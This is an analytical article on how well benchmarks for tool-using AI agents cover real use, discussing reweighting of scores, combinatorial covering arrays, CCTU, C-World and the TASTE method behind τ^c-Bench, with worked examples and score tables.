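A single source can be broad. *C-World* (Xi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is a system for training and testing agents with 5,571 working tools, all from Smithery. The tools come from 276 MCP servers and connect to 204 applications, including Gmail and GitHub. Unlike FTRL's tools, most of them exist because someone wanted to use the application, so this breadth matters for realism.

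Xi and colleagues evaluated models on a much smaller test set of 50 scenarios. To use every tool at least once, a model would need to use an average of about 111 different tools per scenario. The model that made the most tool calls averaged 52 per scenario, so even if every call had been to a different tool, it would have used fewer than half of the tools.

Xi and colleagues' method of creating tasks helps to vary the scenarios. The system picks one to three tools at random and searches for related ones. It then takes tools from each server in turn, so no single application dominates. A language model writes a request that needs these tools, and the system checks and revises it. A final rewriting step removes the tools' names, because an agent could otherwise find the right tools by matching keywords.

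This procedure produces a variety of tasks, but not in proportion to how often people need each kind. A random choice can start a scenario from an obscure tool as easily as from a popular one. The library, however, is weighted toward popular, general-purpose tools, which Xi and colleagues preferred when they selected its servers. The final mix therefore matches neither employment nor any of the records of use above.

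Xi and colleagues acknowledge that 50 scenarios can't cover all the combinations of tools, servers and constraints, and that results may differ in rare domains. They say that mixing applications within each scenario partly addresses this. They also report that small models trained on C-World material did better on a separate benchmark, MCP-Universe, where one rose from 4.4% to 15.3%. This is evidence that the library is useful for training, but it doesn't show that scores on the 50 scenarios would hold for other tasks.

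C-World has 5,571 tools available for testing, but it tests agents on 50 scenarios, so any claim about agents' performance has to rest on those 50 scenarios.

### The gap between a benchmark and its target

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, put the problem in mathematical form. Let *P*<sub>deploy</sub>(*s*) be the share of real use made up by situation *s*, and *P*<sub>bench</sub>(*s*) its share of the benchmark. Let *m*(*a*, *s*) be the result of agent *a* in that situation, which for a simple pass rate is the chance of success. The quantity of interest is

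T(a) = sum over all s of P<sub>deploy</sub>(s) × m(a, s)

but the average score on a benchmark estimates

B(a) = sum over all s of P<sub>bench</sub>(s) × m(a, s)

The tasks in a benchmark can differ from the work agents do even if every test case is scored perfectly. Qi and colleagues stress that benchmarks usually cover a narrower range of situations than real use, and that rare but serious situations are the most likely to be missing. They rated seven well-known benchmarks on eight aspects of agent behaviour and its setting. None had operational limits, social context or the seriousness of consequences as a main target.

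If a benchmark includes every type of task but in the wrong proportions, reweighting corrects the mix. It multiplies each case's result by its task type's share of the target divided by that type's share of the benchmark.

People already do this. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) predicts how a model will score on a new set of programming problems by reweighting its results on an existing set, using statistical models of the two sets to calculate the weights. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes that benchmark authors publish reweighted scores for a few typical settings. For a test of school and university subjects, for example, they would need the score in each subject and the share of users' questions in that subject. Scores can't be reweighted this way if a benchmark reports only one overall score.

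### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark contains 100 cases, of which 80 are kind A and 20 are kind B. The agent succeeds on 90% of A and 50% of B, so its raw score is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

The target population is 30% A, 40% B and 30% C, and the benchmark has no cases of C.

| Kind | Share of benchmark | Score | Share of target | Weight per case | Contribution to target score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
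| A | 80% | 0.9 | 30% | 0.375 | 0.27 |
| B | 20% | 0.5 | 40% | 2 | 0.20 |
| C | 0% | Unknown | 30% | Undefined | 0 to 0.30 |

Reweighting works for A and B, which together contribute 0.47 to the target score. It doesn't work for C, because the source has no C tasks and the weight would be 0.3 divided by zero. The target score could therefore be anywhere from 0.47, if the agent fails every C task, to 0.77, if it completes them all. The raw score of 0.82 is too high even if the agent is perfect at C.

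The range is 0.30 wide because C makes up 30% of the target. In *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025) prove a similar result for medical and social research, where some people may have no chance of receiving a treatment and others no chance of going without it. They estimate the effect where the data allows a comparison and assume the best and worst possible outcomes elsewhere. The width of their range depends directly on the share of people without a comparison.

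Leaving C out and dividing 0.47 by the remaining 70% gives 0.67, which is a correct estimate for a population that contains only A and B. Susmann and colleagues point out that the equivalent step in their field changes what is being estimated. Someone who needs to know how the agent will handle all the work can use 0.67 only by assuming that C is about as hard as the average of A and B.

*Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) suggests gauging how risky such an assumption is by leaving out a group that researchers did observe and measuring the resulting error. In this example, someone who had tested only A would estimate 0.90 for A and B together, when the correct figure is 0.67. This 23-point error shows that one kind of task can be a very poor guide to another, though the agent's score on C remains unknown.

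Even for the kinds of work it can handle, reweighting makes most of the estimate depend on the 20 B cases out of the benchmark's 100. One extra failure on a B case lowers the target score by 2 points, while one on an A case lowers it by less than 0.4 points.

### What the weights take for granted

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states two conditions for this kind of reweighting. The source must cover everything in the target, but it does not cover C. The relationship between a task's features and its outcome must also be the same in the source and the target. In the example, the agent must succeed on 90% of A tasks in real use, as it does in the benchmark. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) builds both conditions into its definition of a deployment-weighted score.

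The second condition is especially a problem for derived benchmarks, because an inherited tool can affect the score. If A stands for look-up questions, then a benchmark built on FTRL measures how well an agent looks things up with FTRL's narrowly matching tools. The agent might do better with a real search service, or worse if that service returns pages of irrelevant results. Knowing how often people ask look-up questions won't correct for either difference.

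Dividing the tasks more finely also makes one of the two conditions easier to meet and the other harder. With broad categories, such as the 23 job families, a source can easily include at least one case of each, but a few legal tasks may represent legal work as a whole poorly. Cases within narrow categories are more alike, but many of those categories will be empty. Measuring coverage by combinations of features has the same problem, because the result depends on which features the designer chose.

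The most direct way to learn about C is to test the agent on new C tasks. If it passed four out of ten randomly chosen tasks, a standard 95% confidence interval for its success rate on C would run from about 17% to 69%. Taking the scores on A and B as given, the target score would then lie between 0.52 and 0.68, so ten tasks would nearly halve the range.

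## What does combinatorial coverage guarantee, and what lies outside it?

Ye and colleagues defend CCTU's reliance on one source partly because FTRL includes every combination of sub-questions. Software engineers have long made similar claims about their tests, and researchers in combinatorial testing have worked out what such claims mean. A small test suite can cover a great many combinations, but only of features that someone chose to vary.

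### Building a covering array

A *factor* is a feature that can differ between tests, and its *values* are the options it can take. The browser might be a factor in testing a web application, with Firefox and Internet Explorer as its values. Testing every combination of values soon becomes impractical, since ten on/off settings already have 1,024 combinations. Testers therefore settle for *t-way coverage*, which means that for any *t* factors, every combination of their values appears in at least one test. A test suite that achieves this is a *covering array*, and testers call 2-way coverage "pairwise".

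A small pairwise suite is easy to build by hand. Suppose a tool-use task has three yes/no features: whether it limits tool calls, whether the answer must be in JSON, and whether some steps depend on earlier ones. The first two features have four pairs of values, so a pairwise suite needs at least four tests. Those four pairs fill the first two columns below, leaving only the third to work out.

| Test | Call limit | JSON answer | Dependent steps |
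|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Test 1 can have "no" for the third feature, dependent steps. Tests 1 and 2 are the only ones without a call limit, so test 2 must have "yes" if "no call limit" is to appear with both values of that feature. Tests 1 and 3 are the only ones without JSON, so test 3 must also have "yes". Test 4 must then have "no", because test 3, the only other test with a call limit, already has "yes".

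There are 12 pairs of values to cover, and each test contains three of them, so the four tests cover each pair exactly once. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the same array to test three switches. But four of the eight full combinations never appear, including the one with all three features. An agent that handles any two of the features but fails when all three are present would pass every test.

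The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of factors. Kuhn and colleagues give an array of 13 tests that covers every 3-way combination of ten on/off settings. The number of tests needed to cover every *t*-way combination of *n* factors with *v* values each is roughly proportional to *v*<sup>t</sup> log *n*, so adding factors requires few extra tests but raising *t* requires many.

### The guarantee and the evidence behind it

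Suppose a program fails whenever a particular combination of at most *t* factor values is present. A *t*-way covering array contains that combination, so at least one test will fail, and the tester will notice if the scoring is correct. This guarantee depends on the array including the right factors and values. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei point out in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* that tests can't detect a fault if they leave out the settings that cause it.

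The guarantee is also of little use if real faults occur only when many factors coincide. In 1999, NIST began studying how many factors real faults require. The table shows the cumulative percentage of failures that testers could trigger with a given number of factors.

| System | 1 factor | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
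| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| TCAS | Not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

The medical devices and network software were already in use, while the browser, server and database were still in development or early release. Researchers had planted the errors in TCAS, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Pairwise tests would have caught from 53% to 97% of the failures, and no failure needed more than six factors to trigger it. Kuhn and colleagues call the data suggestive but not conclusive.

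They suggest that this may come from how people write programs. Software fails on a combination when its code branches on that combination, and most branches involve few variables. Of 7,685 branching statements in aircraft software, 74% depended on a single variable and 94% on at most two.

### Why language models may be different

That explanation doesn't carry over to a language model, which has no branches that each check one or two named settings. Any word in the prompt can affect the output, and so can its position and the text around it. Researchers have to test whether a few factors still account for most failures.

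*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested small models that answer questions about pictures. It altered each picture in five ways, such as blurring it, and each question in five ways, such as adding typing errors. With four strengths of each alteration, every question had 400 versions that combined a picture change with a wording change. For two Qwen models, 26–29% of the questions that passed every separate alteration failed in at least one combined version, although fewer than 0.6% of the combined versions failed. When Wan and Wang reran the failures, about 90% occurred again, so chance doesn't explain most of them.

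A pairwise covering array for this problem needs 25 of the 400 versions. Testing those 25 found only 53–57% of the vulnerable questions. Trying the strongest alterations first found 65–68% with the same number of tests, and an order based on other models' failures found about 80%.

The coverage figure for the same 25 tests depends heavily on the choice of factors. Wan and Wang treated the type and strength of each alteration as separate factors, four in all, and the tests cover 100% of the pairs of values. They could equally have used two factors, the altered picture and the altered question, with 20 values each. There would then be 400 pairs, and the same tests would cover 6% of them.

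Covering arrays have nonetheless worked fairly well on at least one language-model problem. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then an old model, changed its answer when the four options in a multiple-choice question were reordered. There are 24 possible orders, but six are enough to put any three options in every order relative to each other. In the four subjects where they also ran all 24, the six orders found 78–100% of the questions with unstable answers. They didn't compare these six with six random orders, so it isn't clear how much choosing them carefully helped.

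They also found that the model sometimes gave different answers to the same version of a question. An ordinary program that handles a combination once will normally handle it again, so a covering array needs to include it only once. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest that tests of language models may have to repeat each combination. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) addresses the same problem by predicting which prompts with no failures so far will fail in further runs. Ye and colleagues ran each CCTU case three times, which helps only a little, because an agent that fails a case 20% of the time still has a 51% chance of passing all three runs.

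### What "all combinations" means in FTRL

FTRL's four structural types come from two yes/no factors: whether a question has dependent steps and whether it has independent parts.

| | No independent parts | Some independent parts |
|---|---|---|
| **No dependent steps** | Single-hop: 50 cases | Parallel single-hop: 50 cases |
| **Some dependent steps** | Multi-hop: 50 cases | Parallel multi-hop: 50 cases |

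All four cells contain cases, so FTRL does cover every combination at this level. But four cases, one in each cell, would have been enough. The other 196 help measure how often agents succeed on each type, but they don't add coverage of these two factors.

The four labels also group together many different structures. Four sub-questions can be arranged in 16 ways, counting only which must come before which. In one arrangement all four are independent, which Ye and colleagues call parallel single-hop, and in another they form a single chain, which is multi-hop. The other 14 all count as parallel multi-hop, whether two short chains run side by side or three separate look-ups feed into a final one. The 50 parallel multi-hop cases average 7.66 sub-questions, and that many sub-questions can be arranged in far more than 50 ways. FTRL therefore covers all four labels but can't cover all the ways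 sub-questions combine.

### How many combinations of constraints does CCTU cover?

Each of CCTU's nine new constraint types had a 50% chance of being included in a case. Including or excluding each type gives 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 possible combinations, so the 200 cases can cover at most 200 of them, or 39%.

Coverage of smaller combinations is much better. There are 126 ways to choose four of the nine types, and each choice has 16 on/off patterns, which makes 2,016 four-way combinations. If every draw were independent, a case would contain any given combination with probability 1/16. The chance that all 200 cases miss it would be

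(15/16)<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.0000025

and the expected number of missing combinations would be 2,016 times that, or about 0.005. Random selection would almost certainly cover everything. This method produces what *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) calls a random test suite, as opposed to a designed covering array. It needs more cases to do the same job. For ten on/off factors, Kuhn and colleagues needed about 150 random tests to cover every four-way combination, compared with 42 designed ones.

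CCTU's draws weren't fully independent, however, because an ordering rule needs a task with dependent steps, and the two rules about parallel calls need a task with independent parts. An ordering rule and a parallel rule can therefore appear together only in the 50 parallel multi-hop cases.

| Where the combination can appear | Combinations | Chance that every case misses it | Expected number missing |
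|---|---|---|---|
| Only in 50 cases, with a 1/16 chance in each | 156 | 4% | 6.2 |
| Only in 100 cases, with a 1/16 chance in each | 660 | 0.16% | 1.0 |
| All others, which have better chances | 1,200 | Close to 0 | 0.01 |
| Total | 2,016 | | 7.2 |

Ye and colleagues report that every case in the finished dataset has at least one resource constraint, such as a limit on rounds or tool calls. If the workflow had only included each type independently with probability one half, about 25 of the 200 cases would have had no resource constraint, so it must have done something more. Because every case has one, at least 12 four-way combinations are certainly missing, namely those with all three resource types off and any one of the other six types either on or off.

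If the workflow redrew the cases that had no resource constraint, the expected number of missing combinations would rise to about 22, and CCTU would still cover roughly 99% of the total. The average number of constraint types per case would be 6.96, which fits the reported average of seven slightly better than the 6.75 that independent draws would give. The cases would contain about 135 of the 512 full patterns, or a quarter. These are estimates, and the later checks for contradictions may have removed other combinations. Counting the constraints in the released cases would give exact figures.

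CCTU's 99% four-way coverage is well above that of the suites in NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples* (2016), mainly because nine on/off factors are easy to cover. In the NIST examples, the 7,489 tests that engineers wrote for spacecraft control software with 82 factors reached 67%, and a suite for train control reached 32%.

Treating each constraint as on or off also hides most of the detail. "Format" is on whether the answer must be JSON, a table or plain text, and a limit on tool calls can be 2 or 20. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) shows that these details matter. It tested all 231 pairs of 22 specific instructions and compared how often a model followed both with how often it would if the two had no effect on each other:

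interaction = P(follows A and B) − P(follows A) × P(follows B)

Fifteen pairs of instructions were logically impossible to satisfy together. Of the other 216, about 12% failed significantly more often than the failure rates for the separate instructions would predict, although the exact share depends on the statistical rule. In one case, the model never wrote exactly five bullet points and included a section on assumptions in the same response. Requiring JSON caused the most conflicts. A suite that combines "some format rule" with "some content rule" may contain none of the pairs that conflict.

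### Crossing structures with topics

The limitations section of the CCTU paper mentions the 28 topic domains and the four structures together, which could suggest that the benchmark covers every topic in every structure. That would require at least one case for each of the 28 × 4 = 112 combinations, and the 200 cases average 1.8 per combination.

Some cells are probably empty. If the 50 cases of each structure fell randomly and evenly across the topics, about 18 of the 112 cells (16%) would be empty. An uneven spread of topics would leave more cells empty. Adding one on/off constraint to the comparison doubles the number of cells to 224, which is more than the number of cases.

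A single case is enough to cover a cell, but it reveals very little about an agent's success rate there. If the agent passes that case, a standard 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%.

Even the four cells with 50 cases each are too small for some purposes, such as testing whether dependent steps and independent parts are especially hard in combination. In thinking mode, GPT-5.2's perfect solve rate was 24.67% on single-hop questions, 10.00% on parallel multi-hop ones, and 17.33% and 20.67% on the two types in between. If each feature lowered the score by a fixed amount, the rate for questions with both would be 13.33%. The actual rate is 3.3 points lower, but the standard error of that difference is between 6 and 11 points, depending on how closely the three runs of each question agree, so the difference could easily be chance.

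### Factors and values that the source lacks

A suite can have perfect coverage and still miss an important factor that nobody listed, such as how users behave. In the published CCTU cases, the user asks a single complete question and sends no follow-up. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* modelled its tasks on real users, who mix requests with clarifications and casual conversation, and none of the 57 models it tested got more than 15% right. The paper concludes that this behaviour, more than artificially complex tasks, is what makes tool use hard.

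The state of the software also lies outside combinatorial coverage. *ComplexMCP* varies the starting conditions of its simulated applications and makes tools fail occasionally. It found that agents often assume without checking that an application is in its default state, and give up after errors they could have recovered from. FTRL's tools are stable by design, so CCTU can't vary starting conditions or tool failures, however many constraints it combines.

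Sometimes the factor is easy to name, but the source contains only one of its values. CCTU's nine constraint types have 144 pairs of values, and CCTU presumably covers them all. Adding a tenth factor, "does the task change any data?", would create 36 more pairs. If all of CCTU's tools only retrieve information, as the published examples suggest, it would cover only the 18 new pairs in which the answer is "no". Pairwise coverage would then fall from 100% to 90% (162 of 180).

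The suite has 90% coverage, but it contains no task in which the agent changes anything. Generating another thousand cases from the same questions and tools would leave coverage at 90%, because recombining existing material cannot introduce new values.

The coverage figure can also go back up without any new tests. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues count only valid combinations and let the user define which ones are relevant. Excluding a combination is sensible when it is impossible, such as an ordering rule for a question with only one step. But a benchmark designer could also declare that changing data is out of scope, and coverage would return to 100%.

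A list of factors is more convincing if it comes from the conditions in which people will use the system. NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* does this for self-driving cars, with a list that includes lighting, rain, fog, pedestrians and animals. A similar list for office agents would almost certainly include whether a task changes data, even if no available dataset had such tasks.

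### Why test combinations that people rarely use?

Combinatorial coverage ignores how common a combination is, which is an advantage for finding failures. If a troublesome combination occurs in one request out of 1,000, a random sample of 200 real requests has only an 18% chance of including it. A covering array is certain to include the combination if it involves at most *t* of the listed factors.

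Kuhn and colleagues describe how this happens in ordinary software. An application runs for months without trouble, then gains many new users, whose account records contain unusual combinations of values that nobody had tested. The conflicting instructions in *Instruction Stacking Collapse* could cause similar failures, since each instruction may work well until a user adds another. A suite like CCTU is good at finding such problems, and its low realism doesn't invalidate the failures it finds. If an agent can't follow a format rule and a call limit together, that is worth knowing even if few users ask for both.

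The overall score of such a suite is misleading when read as a success rate for ordinary use. CCTU's 50% draws are good for coverage, but they also determine how many rules an agent faces. Suppose an agent always finds the information it needs and obeys each rule 80% of the time, independently of the others. If each of nine possible rules appears in half of all tasks, the agent completes (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8)<sup>9</sup> = 39% of tasks without a violation. If each appears in only a fifth of tasks, the same agent completes (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8)<sup>9</sup> = 69%.

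Drawing the rules at the lower rate would make the score more realistic if users impose so few, but it would greatly reduce coverage. There are 126 ways to have four of the nine rules in force at once, and 200 cases drawn at that rate would miss about 91 of them on average. Reweighting the existing results could correct for the number of rules, but that requires knowing how often users impose each one.

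## What happens when the same environments are tested with more varied tool sequences?

Combinatorial coverage ignores order, but a tool-use task is a sequence of actions. A customer can change a flight and then cancel the booking, but not the reverse. Keren and colleagues therefore measure a benchmark's coverage by its *tool sequences*. A task's tool sequence is the ordered list of tools that leads to the correct end state, without the inputs to each tool.

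By this measure, τ²-Bench makes little use of its own environments. In a corrected version of the benchmark, the 50 airline tasks have only 30 different tool sequences, with an average of 2.84 calls. Task writers normally think of a customer's situation first and then work out which tools it needs, so the tool combinations depend on which situations they think of. Keren and colleagues reverse this order with TASTE (Task Synthesis from Tool Sequence Evolution), which selects varied tool sequences and then generates a customer situation to fit each one. The resulting benchmark, τ^c-Bench, has as many tasks as the corrected τ²-Bench, with 50 for airline and 114 each for retail and telecom.

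### Sampling tool sequences

Most random sequences of tools make no sense, so TASTE needs a way to produce sensible ones. It uses an *n-gram model*, a simple statistical model that chooses each item in a sequence from the few before it. Here the items are tools, and the model looks at the previous two. It is "contrastive" because it keeps separate counts for plausible and implausible sequences. The probability of choosing tool *t* after context *c* is proportional to

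(S<sup>+</sup>(t | c) / S<sup>−</sup>(t | c)<sup>λ</sup>)<sup>T</sup>

where S<sup>+</sup> comes from the plausible sequences and S<sup>−</sup> from the implausible ones. Both have the same form:

S(t | c) = (times t followed c + 0.1) / (times any tool followed c + 0.1 × number of tools)

Keren and colleagues set λ, which controls how much the bad examples count, to 1. The exponent T falls from 3 towards 1 during training. A high T exaggerates the differences between tools, so the model begins with combinations it has good evidence for and samples more freely as T falls.

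Suppose the last two steps looked up a booking and cancelled it. The plausible sequences contain this context ten times, and eight of those times the next step sends the customer a compensation certificate. The implausible sequences also contain it ten times, followed once by a certificate and nine times by a change to the cancelled flights. With T = 1, sending the certificate scores 8.1/1.1 = 7.4, and changing the flights scores 0.1/9.1 = 0.01. A tool that has never followed this context in either set scores 0.1/0.1 = 1, so untried tools rank between the good and bad ones and the model keeps exploring.

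The initial counts come from the tool sequences of the original tasks. The model then makes 3,000 attempts to generate new sequences of up to 15 calls each, and the language model Gemini-3-Flash judges whether each could come from a realistic request. It is instructed to accept unusual sequences but reject those that, for example, change a record without first looking it up. When it rejects a sequence, it identifies the faulty steps, and only combinations ending in those steps count as bad.

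In the airline domain, 6.7% of sequences passed the judge when every tool was equally likely to be chosen, compared with 86.7% for the trained model. Both percentages are multiples of one thirtieth, so the samples may have been small. The same judge also appears to have supplied the training labels. If so, the improvement mainly shows that the sampler learned that judge's standards.

### Choosing sequences that differ

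TASTE then draws 2,000 different sequences per domain and selects 50 or 114 of them. It compares sequences by *weighted edit distance*, the smallest total weight of the edits needed to turn one into the other. Adding or removing a tool has a weight of 1, as does replacing a tool that reads data with one that changes it. Replacing a tool with another of the same type has a weight of 0.66, or 0.33 if their names also begin with the same word, like search_direct_flight and search_onestop_flight.

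For example, take these two sequences:

- get_user_details → search_direct_flight → book_reservation
- get_reservation_details → cancel_reservation → send_certificate

The three replacements add 0.33, 1 and 0.66 to the distance, for a total of 1.99. If the only difference were a search for one-stop flights instead of direct ones, the distance would be 0.33.

A clustering algorithm groups similar sequences and keeps the most central one in each group. This selection is designed for variety. Each group supplies one task regardless of how many customers would need that sequence, so the tasks don't reproduce the frequencies in any target population.

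### From a sequence to a finished task

For each sequence, a language model invents a customer with a reason for every step, along with the database records the task needs. This produces a *base task*, with a cooperative customer and clear instructions. A second stage makes the task harder without changing the correct tool sequence. The table shows both versions of one airline task, in which the customer is a Gold member called Liam Cohen.

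| Tools, in order | Base task | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| get_user_details, get_reservation_details | Gives his user ID and both booking references | Makes the agent find the bookings |
| search_onestop_flight, update_reservation_flights | Moves his flight from San Francisco to New York to 5 June, via Chicago | Has a similar booking to Newark, and wants to pay with a card that isn't on file |
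| list_all_airports | Asks which airports the airline serves | Same |
| get_reservation_details, get_user_details, update_reservation_baggages | Asks about his other booking, has the agent recheck his membership, and adds two bags | Claims to be a Platinum member |
| search_direct_flight | Asks about flights from Seattle to Los Angeles | Same |
| send_certificate | Asks for $50 for a delay | Demands $150 because three people were delayed |

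Some of the customers' requests are contrived. In the base version, Cohen asks the agent to recheck his membership because the sequence contains a second get_user_details. In one retail task, a customer asks for the list of product categories three times, once claiming to have closed it by accident. A judge that accepts unusual sequences will accept these too, and nobody has measured how often real customers behave this way.

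Before a base task goes further, programs check that its records exist and its correct tool calls run, and a language model checks it against company policy. A *verifier agent* then attempts the task. As hints, it gets the correct tool calls in shuffled order with about 30% of their inputs hidden, so it has to get the missing details from the customer or the database.

Keren and colleagues tested the verifier on 136 of the original airline and retail tasks, 17 of which had known faults. All the airline tasks it passed were valid, as were 97% of the retail tasks it passed. But most of the tasks were valid to begin with, and the retail figures imply that it passed about two of the nine faulty retail tasks. If half of the new retail tasks reaching it were faulty, the same error rates would leave faults in about a fifth of those it passed. The finished benchmark provides better evidence. Of its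 278 tasks, 263 were solved by at least one tested agent, and Keren and colleagues checked the other 15 by hand and found them all valid.

The hardening step uses Gemini-3-Pro to add misleading records, such as the Newark booking, and to rewrite the customer so that they make false claims, withhold information or demand things that policy forbids. If the harder version fails the checks, TASTE tries a milder one, and if that also fails, it keeps the base task. The benchmark cost $725 to generate, or about $2.60 per task.

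### How much did coverage increase?

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of tools an agent uses at least once. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents, includes this measure but points out that a single trivial call to a tool counts as much as varied use of it. *VISTA* (2026), a toolkit for simulating users, also measures the variety of transitions from one tool to the next and how much whole sequences differ from one another. Keren and colleagues use similar measures.

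| Measure | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average calls per task | 2.84 → 11.36 | 4.82 → 10.66 | 4.53 → 6.50 |
| Weighted edit distance between tasks | 3.76 → 8.42 (+124%) | 4.89 → 7.07 (+45%) | 4.32 → 5.50 (+27%) |
| Type-token ratio | 0.37 → 0.78 (+111%) | 0.39 → 0.65 (+67%) | 0.38 → 0.71 (+87%) |
| Tool-frequency entropy | 2.60 → 3.50 (+35%) | 3.23 → 3.38 (+5%) | 3.86 → 4.34 (+12%) |
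| Different pairs of consecutive tools | 20 → 133 | 65 → 127 | 57 → 279 |

The *type-token ratio* is the number of distinct runs of tool calls divided by the total number of runs, here averaged over run lengths of two to six calls. The sequence A, B, A, B contains three pairs (AB, BA, AB), two of them distinct, so its ratio for pairs is 0.67. Tool-frequency entropy is highest when a benchmark uses all its tools equally often.

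The 124%, 111% and 35% gains that Keren and colleagues highlight all come from the airline environment, where the sequences also became four times as long. Longer sequences can differ in more places, so length probably explains part of the rise in edit distance. The type-token ratio is more convincing evidence of variety, because longer sequences usually repeat more, which lowers the ratio.

The original answers also understate the work involved, since they often leave out look-ups that an agent needs. Keren and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the shortest successful run of each task. Edit distance then rose by 60% in the airline and retail domains but by only 6% in telecom. Barres and colleagues had already built the telecom tasks by combining small faults, such as a phone left in airplane mode, into 2,285 possible tasks and selecting 114. That may be why TASTE increased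 edit distance less there.

Even so, the new tasks do use more varied tool sequences. The entropy figures imply that there are 14 airline tools, which can form 196 ordered pairs. The original tasks used 10% of those pairs, and the new ones use 68%.

### What happened to the scores?

Keren and colleagues tested six agents, five of them with two language models playing the customer. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed in a single run, first on the corrected τ²-Bench and then on τ^c-Bench.

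| Agent | Simulated customer | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | Gemini-3-Flash | 72 → 34 | 88 → 44 | 90 → 55 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5.2 | 82 → 56 | 87 → 55 | 94 → 61 |
| GPT-5.2 | Gemini-3-Flash | 57 → 49 | 92 → 59 | 55 → 44 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 58 → 34 | 69 → 61 | 62 → 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini-3-Flash | 72 → 64 | 67 → 54 | 81 → 72 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | Gemini-3-Flash | 49 → 41 | 47 → 47 | 53 → 48 |
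| DeepSeek-3.1 | GPT-5.2 | 48 → 36 | 67 → 54 | 80 → 61 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Gemini-3-Flash | 58 → 21 | 79 → 36 | 35 → 27 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | GPT-5.2 | 66 → 36 | 60 → 50 | 46 → 33 |
| Qwen-32B | Gemini-3-Flash | 50 → 13 | 48 → 27 | 40 → 38 |
| Qwen-32B | GPT-5.2 | 36 → 10 | 56 → 39 | 28 → 31 |

Of the 33 scores, 31 fell, one stayed the same and one rose. The median fall was 15 percentage points. Qwen-32B's three-point rise in telecom could easily be due to chance, since the standard error of that difference is about six points.

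Where Gemini-3-Flash had scored 0.82 or higher on single runs, it fell to 0.44–0.61 on the new tasks. The paper's abstract reports a fall from 0.82–0.94 to 0.28–0.61, but the 0.28 comes from a stricter measure that requires an agent to pass all three of its runs. The ranking also changed. With the same simulated customer, Gemini-3-Flash tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the original airline tasks but scored 30 points below it on the new ones.

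### Breadth or difficulty?

The new tasks are more varied, but they are also longer and have customers designed to mislead the agent, so the scores alone can't show which of these changes the agents struggled with. Keren and colleagues conclude that high scores on existing benchmarks often reflect saturation rather than robust ability.

Comparing the base and harder tasks gives a rough estimate of how much of the drop in scores hardening explains. Two agents' success rates in the airline and retail domains were 36–55% lower, in relative terms, on the harder versions. Gemini-3-Flash scored 34% on the finished airline tasks when it also played the customer. If hardening lowered its score by a proportion in that range, it would have scored between 53% and 76% on the base tasks, compared with 72% on the originals. Hardening would then explain at least half of its 38-point drop, and possibly all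 of it. The same calculation for retail attributes at least 56% of the drop to hardening.

How far success falls also depends on which model does the hardening. With GPT-5.2, success fell by only 16–37%. Keren and colleagues chose Gemini because its versions were harder.

Changing the customer's behaviour can lower scores without any new tool sequences. In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks of τ³-Bench, the successor to τ²-Bench, and searched for customer behaviour that would make agents fail. They tested the behaviour on tasks they hadn't used in the search and excluded conversations in which the customer made the task impossible. GPT-5.4's score fell from 81.5% to 56.2% in telecom, from 86.7% to 76.7% in airline and from 78.4% to 71.6% in retail. The telecom fall is larger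 than nine of the 11 falls in the table above.

Even a gap between the original and base tasks wouldn't measure the effect of breadth. The base tasks need many more calls, and within τ^c-Bench, agents scored 13–20 points lower on long tasks than on short ones. Barres and colleagues had found the same pattern in telecom with models from early 2025, which scored close to zero on tasks with more than seven actions. But the base tasks also have unusually helpful customers, which should make them easier.

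A fair test of breadth would compare familiar and unfamiliar tool combinations in tasks of the same length, with equally cooperative customers. If an agent handles the new combinations as well as the old ones, its average score will stay the same, but the evidence for that score will be stronger.

### The AppWorld extension

Keren and colleagues also applied TASTE to AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write Python code to operate simulated apps, with no simulated user. They learned tool sequences from 147 existing solutions, used GPT-5.4 to write 50 base tasks, then made harder versions. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

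| Agent | Original tasks (24) | Base tasks (50) | Harder tasks (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5 | 86.0 | 56.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 75.0 | 84.0 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.2 | 84.0 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 41.7 | 84.0 | 54.0 |

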